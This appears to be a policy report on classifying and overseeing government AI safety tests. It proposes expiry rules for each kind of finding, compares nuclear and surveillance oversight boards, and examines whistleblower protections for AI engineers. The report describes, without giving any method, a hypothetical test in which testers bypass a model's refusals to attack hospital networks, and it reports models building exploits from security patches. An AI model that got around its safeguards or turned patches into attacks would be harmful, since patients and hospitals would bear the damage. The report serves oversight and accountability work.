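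After the war, Groves asked Tolman for a general policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, sorted topics into those to release immediately, those to consider releasing and those to keep secret. The committee accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would "weaken us disastrously" perhaps 20 years later. Under the resulting procedures, both a scientific reviewer and the director of the organization that produced a document had to examine it. By the end of 1946, this process had declassified about 500 documents.

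Tolman's committee considered releasing information simply because nobody could keep it secret, but decided this wasn't reason enough. In 1947 the AEC told its reviewers that, for certain topics, foreign publication didn't justify declassification. A rule tied to open-weight models would depart from this tradition. That makes sense for capability findings, because the government gains very little by refusing to confirm something anyone can test on a downloaded model.

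The early releases also had strong support from scientists who wanted to publish their research and, later, from companies that wanted to build reactors. Nobody with comparable influence was asking for the records of the plutonium injections, and in April 1947, while the AEC was continuing Tolman's policy, Colonel Haywood told his staff to keep such records secret. AI safety findings could similarly stay secret, since a developer may be happy for the public to hear how capable its model is but has no commercial reason to want its failures released. An expiry rule for AI therefore has to cover safety findings explicitly.

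### An expiry rule for each kind of finding

The rule below gives each of the five kinds of AI safety information an event that ends its classification, and a deadline in case the event never happens. The rule is only an illustration that no agency has adopted, and its time periods are rough judgments that officials would need to adjust with experience.

| Kind | What ends the classification | Deadline without a renewal |
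|---|---|---|
| Details an attacker could use | Six months pass after a repair becomes available | One year after the finding |
| Capability findings | The developer releases the model, or an open-weight model does as well on the same test | Six months |
| Safeguard failures | The developer repairs the safeguard or withdraws the model | 90 days |
| Incident records | Investigators finish removing any exploit from the record | 60 days, but victims hear immediately |
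| Rules and thresholds of the tests | Testers retire the questions or replace the threshold, or an open-weight model passes it | One year; the scope of the tests is public from the start |

The second row covers what the model did and how often. The technique that got it to do so belongs in the first row, along with pathogen protocols. Because there may never be a fix for either, a missed deadline should send them to an outside reviewer instead of releasing them, so that a clerical error doesn't make instructions for a virus public.

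For everything else, secrecy would end unless someone renewed it. The person who approves a renewal should work outside the office that classified the finding, and outside the agency that ran the test if possible. The request would have to identify the sensitive passages, describe the harm and explain why removing those passages wouldn't be enough. A renewal would last no longer than the original classification period. The agency would publish how many renewals it had requested and received. When a classification ended, the agency would have to publish the finding without waiting for a request.

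Someone also has to decide when an open-weight model counts as equivalent. The answer depends on the test. In AISI's results, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long attack. The laboratory should therefore rerun its original test on each leading open-weight model. It wouldn't need the developer's permission, and the US government has already done similar work in public. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still well behind the strongest closed American models. The rule also needs deadlines, because a government that was slow to run these tests could delay the release of a finding.

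Officials could adopt much of this now. The executive order already lets them tie the end of classification to an event, so the NSA could write these events into its guide for AI tests. Independent renewal and compulsory publication would probably need a new executive order or a law.

Suppose the laboratory runs the hospital test in January 2027 and immediately sends hospitals a general warning. The developer releases the model in February, and the public learns that it can break into a weakly defended hospital network. In March the developer repairs the model's refusals. The laboratory then discloses that the old refusals failed in an afternoon, and the date it told the developer. The software maker releases its update in May, and the details of the flaw become public in November.

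If a criminal attacks a hospital that November, ten months after the test, the hospital can sue, and its best evidence will already be public. The government could hardly claim that the test's date and result were still state secrets. Under a ten-year classification, both would have stayed secret until January 2037. But the details published that month could also help the attacker if the hospital still hasn't installed the update.

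### Objections to a fast expiry rule

Attackers can compare a software update with the old version to find the flaw it fixed, and AI has made this much easier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

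This is a serious problem for any rule that waits for an update, but it also weakens the case for secrecy afterwards. If attackers can reconstruct the flaw from the update within days, withholding the details for six months protects hospitals that are slow to install it mainly from less skilled attackers. Hospitals would probably gain more from money and staff to install updates quickly than from longer secrecy.

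Fast releases also lead to mistakes. In early 1973 about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents at Los Alamos in 33 days, or about 470 per person per day, and declassified 234,315. Quist recounts that in 1978 a library visitor without a clearance found significant weapons design information on the open shelves. Congressional investigators later reported that 6 percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. In response, the government treated all the documents declassified in that program as secret again until someone had checked them, which would not have helped if a foreign government already had copies. Agencies could reduce this risk by putting exploits in a separate addendum when they first write a report, so that reviewers have much less to check under a deadline.

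Renewals might also become routine, as they did for secrecy orders on inventions. A reviewer might see hundreds of requests a year, all describing grave harm from disclosure, and never hear from the hospitals that would benefit from it. Most reviewers would then approve nearly everything. Publishing the approval rate would expose the habit but might not change it. A limit on renewals would do more. For example, after two renewals, only the head of a department could extend the secrecy of a safeguard failure, and would have to tell Congress why. The panel's backlog also suggests that an outside reviewer without enough staff will create another queue. Agencies have little reason to complain about the delay if cases stay secret while they wait for review.

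The hardest objection to answer is that even a rule requiring fast disclosure comes too late for people who are in danger now. If an attacker gains access to a patient's infusion pump in February, a disclosure in November doesn't help that patient. One critic of open release argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Only an early warning could protect the patient, but sometimes a warning has to wait because it would lead attackers to an unrepaired flaw.

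## Would overseers with security clearances catch concealment?

Overseers with clearances sometimes catch concealment, but they need much more than a clearance. The US nuclear weapons complex has had a safety board with security clearances since 1988. In the first half of 2026 the Energy Department refused eight of the board's requests for access, and none of the reasons it gave concerned anyone's clearance. In January 2025 President Trump removed two members of a second board, which reviews secret surveillance programs, leaving it without the quorum it needs to act. Executive Order 14409 creates no such board for classified AI tests.

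An overseer needs four things:

1. **Access to the raw record.** It has to read the logs and incident reports themselves, because a summary may leave out the hazard.
2. **Independence from the program.** The people it checks shouldn't be able to appoint, pay or dismiss it.
3. **Technical skill.** It has to notice when a test was too easy or a result is missing.
4. **Power to compel a remedy or publish a finding.** Otherwise it can only share the secret.

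In the hospital test, an overseer with all four could read the log of the failed refusals, see why they mattered, and make the laboratory warn hospitals.

### The nuclear safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) after the weapons plants had policed themselves for decades. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) attributes the board's creation to pressure from workers and residents and to revelations of reckless operations. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

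The law requires the Energy Secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the board considers necessary, as DNFSB (2026) reminded him in an April letter. He may refuse only a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the access for their work.

The board's power is weaker. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the Secretary, which the department doesn't have to follow, as the trade publication Exchange Monitor points out. But the Secretary must accept or reject each recommendation publicly, which makes the board politically harder to ignore.

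This was enough to change practice at Los Alamos. In October 2009 the board issued a recommendation about the laboratory's plutonium building. The laboratory's own safety analysis showed that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose a member of the public to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material, moved plutonium into stronger containers and reinforced parts of the building. The board publicly refused to treat the risk as acceptable, but it didn't uncover a secret, because officials had already approved the analysis containing the dose figure. Some concerns remained after the laboratory's changes, and the board sent the department another report on safety at the building in October 2025, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

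The Savannah River plant handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. In 2019 the board recommended better protection for workers near the tritium buildings, who could receive large radiation doses if an earthquake started a fire. The department rejected the recommendation but kept upgrading the plant's safety systems, and the board then required yearly reports on the upgrades. The department missed the April 2026 report without explanation.

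GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites earlier assessments that blamed a decline in the board's effectiveness largely on "dysfunctional relationships" among its members, though GAO found that the board had since fixed most of the problems.

### How the safety board lost access

The board now has one member. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), it has not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, and it lost its quorum of three when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chair's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. Congress contributed to the problem by barring most members by law from staying on after their terms expire.

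GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. The department never had to obey the board's recommendations, so the main loss is that the Secretary no longer has to answer them. Before he left, the acting chair gave senior staff the power to require reports from the department, but the department has ignored many of these requirements.

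Access collapsed soon afterwards. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) had no denials to report to Congress. A year later, DNFSB (2026) described its access problems as "the most significant in its history". The eight refusals came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, and several followed a memo that senior officials had issued on March 10. They included these four:

| What the board's staff wanted | The reason for refusing |
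|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety call among the weapons sites | The call was only for the agency and its contractors |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12, the plant that lost the mercury | They contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information |
| Technical reviews supporting two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at the Pantex plant | They were for internal purposes |
| Schedules of hazardous nuclear experiments in Nevada | They went beyond the board's mission |

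The board also had to abandon a review at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear warheads. The board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on the weapons, because stray current in a nuclear explosive is extremely dangerous. They asked for 33 documents, but in March the agency paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction.

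The department has a serious argument about scope, because the board's authority covers only defense nuclear facilities and the weapons sites also contain other buildings. Officials may also discuss early plans less frankly if an overseer is listening. But the law lets the board judge what access it needs, and a redaction meant to remove irrelevant material can also remove information about a hazard. This account comes mostly from the board, which has an interest in its own access. The board had asked the Secretary to give his side by May 30, and he had not replied by July 10. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the restrictions in Nevada.

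Losing routine reports probably matters more than losing any single document, because staff who read weekly highlights can notice a problem that nobody has told them about. If they have to request each document by name, they can find only the problems they already suspect.

Some department officials told the board that they hadn't answered certain requests because it lacked a quorum. The board replies that the officials' legal duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members it has. If the officials were right, a president could end the board's access to information by not nominating new members.

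Congress has fixed this sort of problem before, but slowly. In May 2018 the department adopted an order limiting what the board could see. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that at a hearing that August, board staff described trouble getting information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos, while officials denied changing their approach to safety. Congress then narrowed the Secretary's power to refuse access, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. In 2021 Congress told the two agencies to write an access agreement. They signed it in February 2022, almost four years after the order, and the restored access lasted about four years.

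The department was also rewriting its safety rules while keeping the drafts from the board. In August 2026 it announced changes to 46 directives and canceled four more. In a November letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), legislators worried that the changes would eliminate standardized reporting of accidents and injuries, and asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate. A functioning board could have raised the same objection before the rules changed.

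### The privacy board and secret surveillance

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs for their effects on Americans' rights. Congress created it as an independent agency after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a board, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Its five members come from both parties and serve six-year terms. They have clearances and can examine classified programs, but they can act on what they find only by advising and publishing.

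Publishing had a large effect in 2014, when the board reported on an NSA program that collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including who called whom and when. A majority concluded that the program had no sound legal basis. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

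The board hadn't discovered the program, though. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it to journalists in June 2013, after it had run for more than a decade. The board had little chance to find it first, because it had gotten its first full-time chair only a month before the leak. The episode shows that cleared reviewers can test an agency's claims in a way outsiders can't, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have revealed a program the public didn't know about.

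The board doesn't always side against the agencies. Later in 2014 it judged the core of another program lawful and valuable. Under that program, authorized by Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, which also captures messages to and from Americans. The board persuaded the government to declassify many details of how the program worked.

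In January 2025 the White House asked the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten didn't, and the president dismissed them. A third Democrat was already due to leave. That left one member, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

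LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that their dismissals were illegal and ordered the government to reinstate them. In July the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), the members' lawyer told the appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President. Even if LeBlanc and Felten win, they will have missed most of two years on the board.

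The staff still published a useful, detailed report on Section 702 shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewing it in April 2026. The FBI's searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 percent had followed the rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The post's author supports the program, but he complained that secrecy rules made one section hard to follow. In 2014 the public could read two members' dissents about the phone records. A staff report has no dissents, so readers can't tell what members of the other party might have objected to.

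### Congress, inspectors general and the GAO

The congressional intelligence committees are independent of the agencies they oversee and can cut a program's funding. Members of Congress don't need clearances, because they hold elected office. But they often lack technical skill and help from people who have it. After a secret briefing on NSA surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that the rules prevented him from consulting staff. He could not evaluate the program, so he kept a copy of his letter. A senator briefed on the AI benchmark without an expert's help would have much the same problem.

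Inspectors general work inside the agencies, so they usually have better access to records. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 FBI files involving national security letters, which demand certain phone and financial records without a judge's approval. In 17 files, his staff found possible violations that the FBI hadn't reported. He published his findings but could not order the FBI to change anything. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

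GAO reports to Congress, so the president can't easily punish it for an unwelcome finding. Its investigators' check of the secret passages about the Green Run was useful, but it came 44 years after the release. Intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO audits, and the June order on AI doesn't give GAO a role.

Even a legal duty to publish may not be enough to prevent concealment. The Pentagon has an independent office that tests whether new weapons work and are safe, and it must post its annual reports online. In 2026, after losing about 74 percent of its staff, the office put all its reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry has some basis,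 but the same argument could justify hiding almost any collection of safety reports.

### Has anyone enforced the ban on hiding wrongdoing?

There seems to be no public record of any agency punishing an official for classifying information to hide wrongdoing. Executive Order 13526 leaves punishment to the official's own agency. The Information Security Oversight Office can report a violation to the head of that agency, but it can't discipline anyone.

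In 2011, J. William Leonard, who had directed the oversight office until 2008, asked it to seek sanctions against officials at the NSA and the Justice Department over a classified document that he thought contained no secrets. The government had prosecuted Thomas Drake, a former NSA employee, partly over that document. Leonard said he had never seen a more "deliberate and willful example" of improper classification. The office dismissed his complaint in 2012. He had argued only that the document should never have been classified. Anyone who complained under the ban on using classification to hide wrongdoing would also have to prove why an official classified it.

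The lack of punishments more likely means that nobody is looking for violations than that violations are rare, because inspectors who sample documents for wrong dates and missing sources have no practical way to find a bad motive. An overseer for AI would do better to check whether hospitals received a warning, which it can do without knowing an official's motive.

### Who could check the classified AI benchmark?

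The NSA both helps set the test and judges the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's errors. For example, if a faulty benchmark made a dangerous model look harmless, the people who wrote the benchmark would also decide whether the model fell below the threshold. The NSA's director must consult other officials, as the think tank IAPS notes, but they can't overrule him, and they all work for the same president.

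The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are nonprofit research organizations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

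The centers have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI or cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the tests, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government buys cloud computing in a similar way, with an outside assessor checking the service and an agency deciding whether to use it. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and money, but thinks the centers' existing contracts make this manageable. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

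The proposal would provide skilled assessors with good access, who would probably catch honest mistakes, such as a broken task or a test that gave the model too little time. It would do less about concealment, because the centers are independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which contains the NSA and pays for much of their work. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center, which would make that center a poor choice to check the agency. The assessors also couldn't overrule a decision, and if they thought the NSA had concealed a finding, they would need the agency's permission to tell the public. Congress could partly fix this by having the assessors report to it directly and publish a short statement of whether they agreed with the NSA.

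Outside evaluators such as METR are further from the government and know a lot about how AI agents fail. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. That is a fair reason not to rely on them alone, but the government could give a few of their staff clearances to check its work. This check would matter more under the bill, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

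However, security clearances can delay what outside evaluators publish, because a cleared person must usually submit later writing on related subjects for government review. METR was able to publish its analysis of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks. If the same staff had also read the NSA's classified results, officials might have wanted to check every paragraph first. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping cleared and uncleared staff on separate projects, though few evaluators have enough people to do this easily.

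The auditors in the White House accord of September 29 would face a different problem. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could be valuable if it read the company's incident logs and had the right to publish what it found. But it couldn't see the government's classified results without a clearance and a need to know, and it would have no authority over the NSA. The auditor might also lack independence. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that AI safety claims still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by outside assessors the companies had chosen.

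### Can an agency choose its own overseers?

An agency can keep out people it doesn't want by denying them clearances. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office opened an inquiry into its lawyers' role in approving the NSA's warrantless surveillance. President Bush refused the investigators the clearances they needed, so the office closed the inquiry. The office reopened it the next year, after a new attorney general took over and the president changed his mind. Courts rarely help, because in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to the executive branch on who may have a clearance.

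Agencies may also have good reasons to reject someone. An overseer of AI tests would see unrepaired flaws in hospital software, and a careless or compromised overseer could do enormous damage. Background checks are therefore reasonable, but the agency under review shouldn't make the final decision. A different agency could do the checks against published standards, with a deadline and an independent appeal. The overseer could keep the clearance for a fixed term.

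This would solve only part of the problem, because governments can control overseers without clearances. The Energy Department has restructured the citizens' board that advises it on cleaning up Hanford. Local groups used to nominate their own representatives, and the board had as many as 70 members, including alternates. The White House is now expected to pick 20 people from 25 applicants, according to Cary in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The department said the change would empower the people who live closest to the site, but those residents lose the right to choose their representatives.

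A better safeguard is to penalize the agency for obstruction. The American AI Security Act already has a similar rule for developers, who may release a model if the government misses its deadline for reviewing it. Congress could write such a rule for overseers. For example, if the NSA failed to hand over the hospital report within 30 days, it would have to send every hospital an unclassified warning and explain the delay to Congress. To keep an empty board from disabling the rule, the law could let career staff invoke it and could keep members in office until the Senate confirmed their successors. A president could still break that law, but would have to do it openly.

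## Could an AI company employee lawfully report a classified hazard?

An AI company employee with a clearance can lawfully report a classified hazard, but only to a few people: cleared managers at her company, an inspector general and, through set procedures, the congressional intelligence committees. She would probably commit a crime by telling a journalist, or a regulator who isn't cleared to know about the hazard. She could lose her job even for a lawful report, because most of the laws that protect people who report classified wrongdoing cover federal employees and contractors, and an engineer at a private AI company may be neither.

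Suppose an engineer at the developer in the hospital test has a security clearance because she helps government testers run her company's models. She reads the classified report and learns that the laboratory got past the model's refusals in an afternoon. Her company hasn't fixed the weakness and plans to release the model in ten days. She raises this with the two executives cleared to discuss it, and they tell her the release will go ahead.

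The release probably breaks no federal law, because review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so the employee can't easily report a violation. She has to rely on laws that also protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. If Congress passed the American AI Security Act, the release might be illegal.

### The criminal penalties

Under the Espionage Act of 1917, a person who lawfully holds information about the national defense commits a crime if they willfully give it to someone "not entitled to receive it" and have reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offense. Congress passed the law before the modern classification system existed, so prosecutors have to prove more than that a document was marked Secret, although the marking helps their case. The law has no exception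 for people who wanted to warn the public, and judges have generally not accepted that motive as a defense.

A separate section covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence. It could apply if an employee's report revealed how the NSA breaks into networks, but it allows people to give such information to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it.

The Atomic Energy Act would matter only if the test had concerned nuclear weapons. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can get ten years in prison, or life if they intend the injury. A lesser offense, punishable only by a fine of up to $12,500, covers contractors' employees who knowingly give the data to an unauthorized person.

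### Telling an inspector general or Congress

Outside her company, the engineer can most safely report the hazard to an inspector general with cleared staff, such as the NSA's. The standard nondisclosure agreement for people with clearances states that it doesn't override their right to report dangers to inspectors general or their rights when communicating with Congress.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a route from there to Congress:

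1. An employee of an intelligence agency, or of one of its contractors, gives an inspector general a complaint about an "urgent concern".
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible or doesn't pass it on accurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first give notice and follow instructions on how to deliver the information securely.

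Even if everyone met these deadlines, the committees might not hear from the engineer until 21 days after she complained and 11 days after the model became public.

She might also fail the test for an urgent concern. The complaint must involve a serious problem, abuse, violation or deficiency in an *intelligence activity*, a false statement to Congress, or retaliation for an earlier complaint. A difference of opinion about public policy doesn't count. The NSA could say that checking a commercial model is cybersecurity work rather than intelligence, and that the company made the decision to release it. She would do better to complain that the NSA knew about the danger and didn't warn hospitals. It's also unclear whether her company counts as a contractor, since it may have given the government access to the model under a voluntary agreement without selling the government anything.

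An employee might instead try to report the hazard directly to her own representative. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but the executive branch has long maintained that employees can't decide for themselves to give members classified information. Many in Congress disagree, and courts haven't clearly settled the matter. There seems to be no public case of anyone being prosecuted for giving classified information to a member of an intelligence committee in a secure room. Going to an ordinary representative's district office is much riskier, because the staff usually have no clearances and the office has nowhere to store the report.

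### Telling a regulator, a court or a journalist

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates infusion pumps, so it is the regulator most likely to act. Some of its officials may have clearances, but a clearance doesn't give them a need to know about this test. The engineer can ask the NSA to brief the FDA, but if the NSA refuses, she can't do it herself.

Courts aren't much better, because she can't put classified facts in an ordinary lawsuit. Filing under seal would keep them from the public, but not from clerks who lack clearances. Even her own lawyer needs a clearance and permission to hear the details. She could use the False Claims Act if her company had cheated the government, for example by lying about its safeguards to win a contract. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the law lets a private person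 sue on the government's behalf and perhaps receive a share of the money recovered. But the state secrets privilege can defeat these suits too. In 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer, used the law to accuse the defense company TRW of faking test results for missile-defense software. The government claimed the privilege, and a judge dismissed her case.

Going to a journalist would be the most dangerous choice. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, who had worked for an NSA contractor, to 63 months in prison for sending a news outlet one classified report. It described Russian attempts to hack people and companies involved in American elections. Winner believed the public ought to know, but this gave her no defense. No whistleblower law would protect the engineer after a similar leak.

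If her company's own tests showed the same weakness, she may be able to describe those to a regulator instead of the classified report, preferably using records that predate the government's test. She may also have signed a nondisclosure agreement with her employer. Breaking it isn't a crime in the way that leaking classified information is, but it could still be very expensive. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, argues that such agreements discourage AI employees from reporting even to Congress.

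### Who would protect her job?

An employee who lawfully reports a hazard could still lose her job or clearance. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 does not ban retaliation. Presidents and Congress later added protections, but each one has a gap.

| Protection | Whom it covers | Where the engineer may fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal civil servants | She works for a private company |
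| Presidential Policy Directive 19 (2012) | Intelligence employees' jobs, and federal employees' clearances | Same reason |
| Intelligence contractor statute, as amended in 2018 | Employees of intelligence agencies' contractors | Her company may not be one, and she can't sue to enforce it |
| Clearance statute, as amended in 2018 | People whose clearance an agency revokes in retaliation | It doesn't stop her company from firing her |
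| Defense contractor statute | Employees of Pentagon contractors | It excludes much intelligence work |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or securities violations | Her report is about a danger to hospitals |

President Obama issued the 2012 directive partly because intelligence employees lacked the protections other civil servants had. Someone who loses an appeal within the agency can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Congress wrote similar rules into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors' employees in January 2018.

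The defense contractor statute is stronger. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger doesn't involve a Pentagon contract. The employee can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others, and can eventually take a retaliation claim to a jury. But the statute excludes employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if their report relates to the agency's activities or if they learned the facts while doing work for the agency. This exclusion applies to NSA contractors, because the NSA is an intelligence agency as well as part of the Pentagon.

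The engineer would therefore be safest if her company sold software to the Army and had no contracts with intelligence agencies. If it also worked for the NSA, the company could argue that the exclusion applies, which would leave her with a weaker statute that only the executive branch enforces. If it had no government contracts, neither statute would protect her. Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* records that the Senate passed a bill on contractors' employees in April 2026. The bill wouldn't help someone whose employer isn't a contractor.

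Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* suggests that some AI employees could use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An employee might be able to do so if her company had told investors that its safeguards were effective when it knew otherwise. She would be reporting fraud against shareholders to protect patients, and she still couldn't quote the classified test.

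### How officials held up the 2019 complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The complaint also alleged that White House officials had moved the record of the presidents' phone call to a system meant for especially sensitive secrets, although the record was sensitive for political reasons. If so, officials used secrecy for much the same purpose as the AEC had when it concealed the plutonium injections.

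Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and on August 26 he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. The law gave Maguire until September 2 to forward it to Congress. He asked the White House and the Justice Department for advice instead. The department concluded that the president's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the complaint wasn't an urgent concern and the seven-day deadline didn't apply.

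Congress learned that a complaint existed only because Atkinson told the House committee on September 9, though he couldn't reveal what it was about. The committee's chairman issued a subpoena, and the committees received the complaint on September 25, about three weeks late. The president fired Atkinson in April 2020.

In Maguire's defense, he had been in the job for ten days when the complaint reached him, and he followed the advice of the government's own lawyers. Their argument had some basis in the statute, which does refer to intelligence activities. But the lawyers worked for the president whom the complaint accused, and their advice stopped a process designed to let Congress hear about such disputes. Congress later amended the definition to cover any intelligence activity of the federal government that is a matter of national security. This removed the argument about the director's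 authority, but officials could still argue that releasing a commercial AI model isn't an intelligence activity. The committees might never ask for the engineer's complaint, because a software release attracts less attention than a call between presidents.

### What nuclear workers gained in 1992

Employees at civilian nuclear plants got federal protection against retaliation in 1978, but those at weapons plants did not. In 1991 a federal appeals court confirmed that the law didn't cover workers at the Savannah River plant. In October 1992, more than 40 years after the Green Run, Congress extended the protection to employees of most Energy Department contractors, but not to those in the Navy's reactor program. The protection is now known as section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act.

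Under section 211, a worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. Since 2005, a worker who has waited a year without a final decision can go to federal court.

For example, Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer on a radioactive waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford, warned in 2010 that the plant's design could allow explosive gas to build up. His employer, URS, removed him from the project within days and later assigned him to a basement office. He took his concerns to the nuclear safety board, which investigated and in 2011 formally criticized the project's safety culture. URS dismissed him in 2013. In 2015 it paid him $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit, though it denied retaliating.

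The channel worked in the sense that an outside body heard the warning and acted on it. But Tamosaitis spent five years fighting for compensation, and few engineers would want to copy him. GAO reported in 2016 that the Energy Department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation by contractors in 20 years. Tamosaitis could also discuss the plant's design publicly, which the AI engineer could not do with classified information.

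Congress came closer to solving the problem of classified reports in 1999. It told the Energy Department to protect people in its defense programs, including contractors' staff, who gave classified evidence of wrongdoing to the department's inspector general, the FBI, or members or cleared staff of the congressional committees that oversee the department. An engineer who tested a model's nuclear knowledge under an Energy Department contract might be protected, but one who learned of the hospital test from the NSA would not.

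### California's law and the federal bills

Of the laws already in force, California's SB 53 is the most useful to the engineer. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If she took the classified report to the NSA's inspector general, SB 53 could therefore protect her job even though she was neither a federal employee nor a contractor.

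SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe the danger could reach the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. An engineer working on safety tests should meet the first condition, and a model that can hack thousands of hospitals might meet the second. But SB 53 can't make it legal to give the state attorney general classified information, or stop a federal agency from revoking the engineer's clearance.

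Congress is considering several bills, but none of the published texts explains what to do with classified information.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it offers her | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Protection for reports to federal or state authorities and managers | Not addressed, and federal secrecy rules prevail |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In committee in both chambers | Protection for "any lawful act" of reporting to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Not addressed |
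| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, with a revision under way | A confidential way to report incidents, but no ban on retaliation | No route for reporting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Protection for whistleblowers, on terms not yet public | Not public |

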